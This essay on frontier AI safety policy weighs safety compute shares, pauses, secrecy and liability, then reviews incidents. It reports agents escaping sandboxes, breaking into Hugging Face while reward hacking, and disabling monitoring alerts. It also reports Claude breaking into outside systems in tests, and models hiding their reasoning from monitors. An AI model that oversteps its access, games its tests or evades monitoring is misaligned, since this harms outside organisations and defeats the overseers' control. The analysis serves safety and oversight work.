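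In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the walls and floor are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime harmlessly with a heat lamp (safety progress), look for it with a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

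Spending more on safety research and slowing capability development can partly replace each other because both keep the frontier from overtaking the range. More money extends the range faster, while a slower pace gives the same researchers more time to extend it. A lab that can't slow down because of its rivals can spend more, and a lab that is short of safety researchers can slow down to give the ones it has more time.

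But a lab that pauses without doing any safety research comes out of the pause with the same safety range. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith estimates how much safety progress would justify a delay. If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more people die in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation's prospects at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, waiting another year would be worth it if that cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could quite easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. How much a year of delay reduces the risk depends on how much safety research people do in that year, so a bigger safety budget also strengthens the case for slowing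 down.

Risk evaluation limits both. Without a reliable way to judge danger, a lab can't tell whether it has spent enough or waited long enough.

### The main objections

Much safety research also makes models more capable. The automated alignment researcher that OpenAI wanted to build, for example, could probably have done capability research too. A lab could therefore meet a safety quota with work it would have done anyway. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work and doubts that a regulator could separate them.

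To discourage labs from using safety compute for capability research, the group would make them publish their safety results and most of the code. A lab that did so anyway would use up its own compute while its competitors shared the benefit. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if labs used it all for capabilities, and raise it towards 25% if the research proved useful. It admits that labs might keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. Publication could also give Chinese labs useful methods, although the group counts slower Chinese progress among the benefits of slowing US labs.

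A more basic objection is that money can't buy time or good researchers. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so ten teams won't finish ten times as fast as one. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", which is why he wants AI to do much of the work. He adds that even AI researchers would need time.

This is a good argument against relying on money alone. It is weaker against parity as a whole, because equal urgency means giving safety research time, and moving compute out of capability research slows the development of the models that safety researchers have to keep up with. Compute can also be the bottleneck. One of Kahn's sources said the superalignment team had to hold back its more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that researchers across the field have done comparatively little work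 on many safety problems, so more of it may bring progress and reduce the risks.

Critics can also object that any particular share is arbitrary, and the way some shares were chosen supports them. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs spend 25% of their compute on safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20% to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. But nuclear plant designers mostly know which accidents to prevent, whereas AI safety researchers are still looking for methods that work. ptd accepts that 25% is too low for such powerful models but defends it as a share labs might agree to, with larger shares to follow.

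A fixed share may also be wrong at particular times even if it is right on average. The AI Futures Project warns that holding capability research to a fixed percentage gains most of the extra time early on, when models are weaker and time matters less. It would prefer that outside assessors estimate each lab's risk and set a monthly limit, but thinks this would take longer to prepare and be harder to do well.

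The reply is that a rough number is better than none, and Gan's simulations give this some support. In them, committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, as long as that research does not also raise capability. A clear number is also easier to enforce than one like OpenAI's 20%, whose meaning the company's own staff could not establish. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a law that would make major AI developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, report the spending publicly and submit to independent verification.

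## Objections to keeping frontier AI inside the labs

Anyone who proposes a waiting period, a capability limit or a fixed share of resources for safety assumes a lab can keep its strongest models inside while the safety work goes on. Some critics think no lab can do that for long enough, and want training to stop. Others think hiding strong models creates new dangers. Still others doubt that AI is as dangerous as the labs claim, or suspect the biggest labs of using such claims to keep competitors out.

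### The case for stopping

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect aligning a superintelligence to take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research as the labs hope. The US lead over China is far shorter. If Lifland's group is right, a US lab that waits until its models are safe will lose its lead before they are. It must then either go ahead with a model it doesn't know how to control or watch a competitor do so.

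Lifland's group proposes that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed set on racing, US labs would resume work, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Meanwhile, the US would look for ways to slow Chinese development. The group welcomes Amodei's waiting period, but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

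One of the deals the group has in mind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that moves towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The two countries don't trust each other, so each would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

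The ban would also cover research that made compliance harder to check. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but if a very strong model could be trained on a few hundred chips, they would have little hope of finding every site that could do it, and a limit on the scale of training would stop working. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

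Some American politicians want a ban without waiting for China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's November essay the night it was published. He said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Their ban would be permanent, whereas Lifland's group would allow superintelligence once people knew how to build it safely.

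Several people who helped build these systems now say much the same. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He also denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. In his experience, executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

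Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Benton had worked on safety there until two weeks earlier.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, once asked companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but his position has since hardened. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), his October open letter to the researchers he had trained, describes how he used to tell himself that the risks were remote and that someone else would deal with them in time, because he needed to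 believe this to carry on with work he loved. By November he wanted companies, governments and lab staff to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

The people most likely to follow his advice to leave are those who worry most about safety, and they would hand decisions about training runs to colleagues who worry less. The advice makes sense only if a safety researcher inside a lab does more to speed the lab up than to restrain it.

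### What lab staff told Axios

In late November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models might be too powerful to release safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios's more than two dozen sources described two technical problems. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, which can teach a strong model to game the tests and get around its guardrails. The second is that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, some sources described tests in which controlling a model had become difficult and at times impossible.

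One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the safety methods in use would then "go out the window". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* gives the longer quotation. If the researcher is right, containing a model until it passes its tests is an unreliable safeguard, because a lab decides how much freedom to give a model by watching how it behaves. A model that can fool the people watching will look safe, so the lab will give it more freedom. More tests won't help if the model can fool those too.

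Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. One option under discussion was to offer the strongest models only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Another was to keep them for internal use only, but that doesn't help if a model deceives its own developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

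With that many sources, the argument inside the two companies is almost certainly real, and neither spokesperson denied it. But two dozen people can't show how common a view is, particularly since worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. Anonymity also hides what each person was in a position to know, so readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that nobody outside the companies can check how serious the danger is, because nobody outside has the models.

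Inc. Russia also notes that OpenAI publicly said on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards, so there were real problems to fix. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) drew on a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, six of whom said that some AI workers were urging executives to pause. Some of those employees may also have talked to Axios.

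A much larger group, the 1,171 employees who signed the July letter, wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" but did not ask anyone to stop. So there is good evidence that many lab employees want to be able to slow down, but much weaker evidence that many want to stop.

### The reply to stopping

Amodei's September essay argues that refusing to build AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. This argument is weaker against Lifland's group than it looks, because the group has a fallback if China won't agree to a deal. But the fallback is a concession, because US labs would go back to work and try to go slowly, which is roughly what Amodei already proposes. The remaining difference is that Lifland's group would use as much of the lead as it could to slow down.

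ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that cutting US labs' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would lose the US a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer before release would reduce the lead less, and could even widen the true gap, since Chinese labs would have less to copy. But delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the lab, so safety researchers would still be trying to catch up with models that improve just as fast.

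Lifland's group says the need for a stop would end once people know with high confidence how to build dangerously capable AI safely. Good behaviour in tests could not provide that confidence, given what the researcher told Axios. A harder trial would be to have one team secretly train a strong model to deceive and a second team try to find out what it was hiding. If the second team kept succeeding over several generations of stronger models, the claim that smarter models will fool their overseers would look doubtful. If it began to fail, that would strengthen the case for stopping much more than additional anonymous sources could.

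### The case against secrecy

The longer a lab holds its models back, the wider the gap also grows between what it has and what outsiders can see. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that labs would hold models back for commercial reasons. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house permanently. They reason that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job is worth a great deal inside the company, and selling access to it would give competitors the same help. As models get better at research, companies have less reason to sell them, and the leading company can use its model to extend its lead.

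In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than one Anthropic had seen earlier in the year. It is therefore weak evidence that labs hoard their best models, though it does show that an unreleased model can do a lot of work inside a lab.

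Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In one, the model is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The lab doesn't know this and puts the model to work building its successor, or even uses it in place of human safety researchers. The model can then use its access to code and computing power to get more, while the people who should catch it rely on its work.

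AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how a flawed model could pass its flaws to its successors as subtle biases that build up over time. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers made "sleeper agent" models, which passed every safety test and then misbehaved when a particular condition arose. The experiment shows that a lab could have such a model and not find out by testing it, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves.

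The other outcome could happen without any AI misbehaving. A company's models improve one another quickly and in private, and the company gains economic and political power without outsiders noticing. By the time courts, regulators, journalists and voters found out, the company might be too powerful to restrain. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

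A milder version of the same power already exists. A lab that decides which companies may use its best model, and when, can greatly help some and greatly harm others. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this "a new form of power" and argues that nobody has settled who should hold it. It also acknowledges the drawbacks of a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors.

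AI Frontiers gives several reasons why companies will do too little to protect their hidden models, even though no lab wants its best model stolen. Security good enough to stop the most capable state-backed attackers would be prohibitively expensive for a single company and would slow its research, so a careless competitor might get ahead. Some of the work, such as fixing bugs in the free software that every lab uses, helps the whole industry, so each lab has a reason to leave it to the others. Good security also takes a long time to build, so a lab that starts only after its first serious theft will be too late.

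### The reply on secrecy

Releasing a model would not prevent either of the outcomes that Stix and colleagues fear. A scheming model inside a lab is just as dangerous after the lab starts selling access to it. Selling access also shifts little power, because the company keeps the weights and can still turn customers away. Publishing the weights would shift power, but permanently and to everyone, including people who want to do harm.

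Critics of secrecy could mostly accept contained development if someone with authority could see inside the labs. AI Frontiers approves of the months of private testing before a release and suggests making better use of them, for example by letting security firms use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Stix and colleagues want labs to test for scheming before using a model internally, to limit who may use it, and to tell selected government agencies what they have. More recently, according to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research warned about labs handing research over to AI and asked for the government to receive reports on how much of the work AI has taken over.

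Embedded evaluators would help somewhat, but more with scheming by AI systems than with the power of the companies that build them. An evaluator whose job is to check sandboxes and monitoring has no particular reason to ask how a company uses its commercial advantage or whom it refuses to serve.

Evidence could weaken both of these fears. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether labs use their internal models with little scrutiny. If outsiders with real access found that internal models worked under safeguards at least as strict as those on released models, the worry about scheming would be much weaker. So far, METR's findings from early 2026 support that worry, since METR thought a small rogue deployment was plausible at the companies it examined.

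The fear about power rests on the prediction that the leading lab will get far ahead of the others. Amodei says the leading US labs are still rarely more than a few months apart, even though Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. If the gap stays that small as AI takes over more of the work, the prediction is probably wrong. But the prediction is about internal models, and outsiders mostly compare released ones, so testing it requires an evaluator with access to several labs' internal models at the same time.

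### The case that the fear is overstated

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most labs use to train their models, called fears of an existential threat a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). According to Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, he also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible, though he favoured auditors.

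Huang treats an AI lab as an ordinary company that is responsible for what it makes. He thinks it should release a product only if it is confident the product is safe, and if development seems to be getting out of control, it should pause, fix the problem and carry on. "We don't need any new laws," he said, in remarks quoted in Business Today's *If you're not confident... don't release it*. He wants governments to apply existing laws, which already make companies answer for the damage they do. He also rejects some labs' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "These are companies with agency," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

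Liability is a more serious alternative to the labs' plans than it may sound. Economists expect a company that has to pay for the harm it causes to buy a precaution whenever

B < p × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the damage an accident would do, and p is how much the precaution lowers the chance of the accident. American judges have used a similar test for negligence since a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. Suppose a better sandbox costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It saves $10 million on average, so the lab should buy it. No regulator has to work out the right safety share or the right length for a waiting period. The lab does so itself, and it knows more about its models than anyone else does.

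Customers also put pressure on labs to align their models. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, expects trust and alignment to become the main things that distinguish one model from another, and thinks any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. The more people use a model, the sooner someone finds its faults and the sooner its developer faces the consequences. A model kept inside the lab avoids this pressure because it has no customers.

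### The suspicion that the rules would serve the leaders

Other critics argue that the rules Amodei wants would secure Anthropic's leading position and hold back smaller competitors, TheWrap reported in September. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. He predicts that testing every model before release through a single body would create a queue like the one at a licensing office while China pulled ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026). Several labs that agreed to slow down together now face an antitrust lawsuit that calls their plans "self-serving", Tom's Hardware reported.

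Amodei's November essay drew the same charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expects the established labs, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep new competitors out. The conservative opinion site Hot Air objected in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that many of the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

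Critics can share this suspicion without reaching Huang's conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. But Karpf also thinks that an unregulated race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and his objection is to letting the industry police itself. In the same week, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

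### The reply on liability and motives

A company can't lose more than it has, which limits what liability can do. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Suppose a lab worth that much ran a 1% risk of an accident that did $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost would be $100 billion to the world but only $15 billion to the lab, because the lab would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The lab would then refuse to spend $50 billion on removing the risk, even though the world would come out $50 billion ahead. Liability wouldn't work at all for the worst accident that Bengio and Coxon have in mind, because nobody would survive to sue.

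Huang's advice not to ship an unsafe product also misses much of the problem, because AI can cause harm without being shipped. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

Having a motive for a claim doesn't make it false, and Huang has a motive too, since Nvidia sells the chips that labs would buy fewer of in a slowdown. Bengio rejects the charge of regulatory capture because slowing down voluntarily would cost the big companies enormous sums, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*. This is a good defence of a lab that slows down alone but a weaker one of a law that binds everybody, because a law might cost the leader less than it costs the companies trying to catch up. Better evidence against the charge comes from people such as Coxon and Benton, who gave up jobs at the company that the rules are supposed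 to favour.

A fair test of Sacks's charge against Anthropic would be whether the company supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors and used auditors with no connection to it. Support would make the charge hard to sustain, while opposition would give it some merit.

Huang is counting on existing liability law to give labs a reason to be careful, and that assumption can also be tested. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, would probably have sought damages from OpenAI if it had owned Hugging Face at the time of the attack. More AI agents are likely to damage other companies' systems. If the victims don't sue, or sue and lose, existing law is not giving labs that reason.

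Huang told Klein he would change his mind if the labs said that there was no way to contain their experiments and that their models would get out and damage the world. In that case, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". This puts him closer to Lifland than his talk of distractions suggests. If the people who told Axios that control was at times impossible described their work accurately, their situation was close to the one in which Huang would close the labs.

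## Whether the boundaries have held so far

Slowing development helps only if labs can use the time to build safeguards that hold, and people disagree about how well the current ones have worked. After finding that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, Anthropic wrote in July that it felt "cautious optimism" about overcoming the problem with tighter controls. Benton thinks the company has avoided something worse partly through luck. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of the evidence on every side comes from the companies' own disclosures.

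### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it never planned to release. In many of the training tasks, sandboxes were meant to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from contacting one another, but both restrictions failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and one first got onto the internet on 26 May.

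An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. On 4 July the agents generated so much activity that a service they shared crashed. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

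OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers on the internet, and some guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

On 11 July the models broke into Hugging Face. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. In its first report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other outside services.

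Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI staff connected the two cases on 20 July and told the public the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents were trying to cheat by getting a high score in a way nobody intended, which developers call reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some carried on because they had read that the test also checked how a model got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

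Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data. One hesitated because attacking an outside company seemed to go beyond its instructions, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Good judgement in most agents is a weak safeguard in a group like this, because a single agent can do the damage and persuade others to help.

OpenAI shut down the main model involved, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also paused some other training, a step it had explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It tightened its sandboxes and began requiring monitoring for every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

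OpenAI's clearest mistake was not running the monitors it used on most of its internal coding agents during these tests. It later found that the models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. But a lab can't measure a model's full hacking ability with those safeguards in place, so the tests that strain the sandbox most also have the fewest other safeguards.

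### What Anthropic found when it checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest case dated from April.

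The tests should have had no internet connection, and Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so there was no working barrier for Claude to get past. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The most serious incident spanned four of the six runs. Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another incident, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, and Claude took credentials from a security company and used them to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, Claude searched roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. When Anthropic published its account, it had managed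 to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

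Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The evidence for the newest model's good behaviour comes from a single run, and the models faced different situations. The cases are better evidence of how instructions affect behaviour. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated removes its main reason to hold back, so a false statement in the instructions can do as much harm as a flaw in the sandbox.

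Anthropic responded by extending its monitoring of test records and checking its outside testers more rigorously. It later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached real systems in January 2026, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*. The cause was again a connection that should not have existed in a partner's test environment.

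In an April test, Anthropic told its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to escape from a sandbox, and it succeeded. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected message, and that the model also published details of what it had done. The escape shows that three months before the Hugging Face break-in, a frontier model could already get out of a sandbox its developer had built to hold it. It shows little about whether the model was misaligned, because Anthropic had asked for the attempt.

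### The training run of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them a stored copy of the web instead. On 20 September, one agent was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from biographical clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot.

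OpenAI had approved the run on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors caught it. They raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today.

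Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

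The agent did no reported damage. OpenAI still stopped all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It added blocks at two independent points in its network and abandoned the model involved, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised this behaviour. A penalty changes a model only after it has acted, so the sandbox still has to contain the model while it is learning.

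The delay between a boundary's first failure and the alert or review that exposed it shrank a great deal over the year:

| Case | First failure | Alert or review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three cases in Anthropic's July review | April at the earliest | 23 July | Up to about 12 to 16 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents before and during the Hugging Face break-in | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days |
| OpenAI's September training run | 20 September | 20 September | Under 15 minutes |

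Most of the gain in OpenAI's case probably came from having monitors running at all. The 54 days also understate how early OpenAI could have acted, since its staff saw the first signs within days. The table can include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company changes which safeguards it relies on as it learns more about a model.

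OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It runs the model's work in low-privilege sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the physical ones) and disconnects the whole cluster from the internet. Models practise browsing on saved web pages. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced this policy in October, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

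To test the new arrangement, OpenAI had teams of agents built on its strongest hacking models try to get out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI had kept a few connections for uses such as logging, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI fixed what it could and reported the rest to the software's makers.

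According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their actions from the monitors. This claim depends on both isolation and monitoring, so it would become weaker if future models got better at hiding.

Critics often ask why labs don't disconnect the machines. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by InfoCom, replied that this would require moving research teams into the data centres, and questioned whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer added that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools. Each change can open a new gap, so tests of the boundary quickly go out of date. OpenAI has set aside computing power to keep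 testing it.

Isolation helps much less during internal deployment, because a model can't do useful work for staff without access to their systems. Employees can let it use the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, limits in the surrounding software, and live monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour in an unreleased model, built for long tasks, that the company's earlier tests had not covered. The model had instructions to keep some test results private but posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then gave staff limited access again.

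In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened and switched off alerts in the system that watches for misbehaviour during two internal coding tasks. Nobody outside the company was harmed, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was checking whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. Agents that help maintain a lab's software may also be able to change its safeguards, which a model in an isolated training run should never be able to reach. In the same month, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported gaps that agents could have used to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

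At the third stage, external deployment, OpenAI relies most on alignment and on the controls built into its products. Its safeguards have been used most at this stage, and several would have applied to the July agents if they had been running as customers' agents do. After release, the model also works on computers that OpenAI does not control. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a post about unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites, so protecting outsiders remains a problem at every stage.

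### Stopping a model in time

OpenAI monitors its models with a series of checks, each using more computing power than the last. Lightweight detectors look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model reads the recent reasoning and tool use in the cases they flag, and an investigating agent can then go through the full history and decide whether to call a person. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

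In November OpenAI added a stop command called Control Room. A research job must have an approved safety case and register with the system, which then has to authorise the job's requests for model output. When a person or a monitor orders a job to stop, Control Room rejects its further requests within 35 seconds. It also rejects every request if it fails, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI put the control in the system that serves the models because researchers constantly rewrite the code of individual jobs.

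CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September, an alert took about 18 minutes to reach a person, and stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A dependable stop command would have prevented the failure that confused the staff, but they would still have had to decide whether to stop the run. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the command or how many of the stops were false alarms. If false alarms are common, staff may become slower to act on real ones.

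OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time to prevent the break-in if someone had acted on the alert.

The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI had already used its investigation of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they should do well when tested on the same incident. Recorded agents also can't react to being monitored. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. The September alert is better evidence, because the monitors caught a new incident while it was happening.

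### How many cases people can review

In August, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had checked more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to more than 21,000 blocked actions. The company also reported sending people about 50 high-priority cases a week.

If the amount of agent activity doubled three times and everything else stayed the same, the number of cases sent to people would also double three times:

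50 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 cases a week

If each case takes two hours, 50 cases a week need 100 hours of work, or between two and three full-time reviewers, and 400 cases need 20 reviewers. A large lab could easily pay 20 reviewers, although it might struggle to find enough people who can judge such cases well. Going from 50 to 400 cases takes three doublings, which may not take long. OpenAI's agent-workdays per researcher have already risen from 0.5 to 5.7, or about three and a half doublings.

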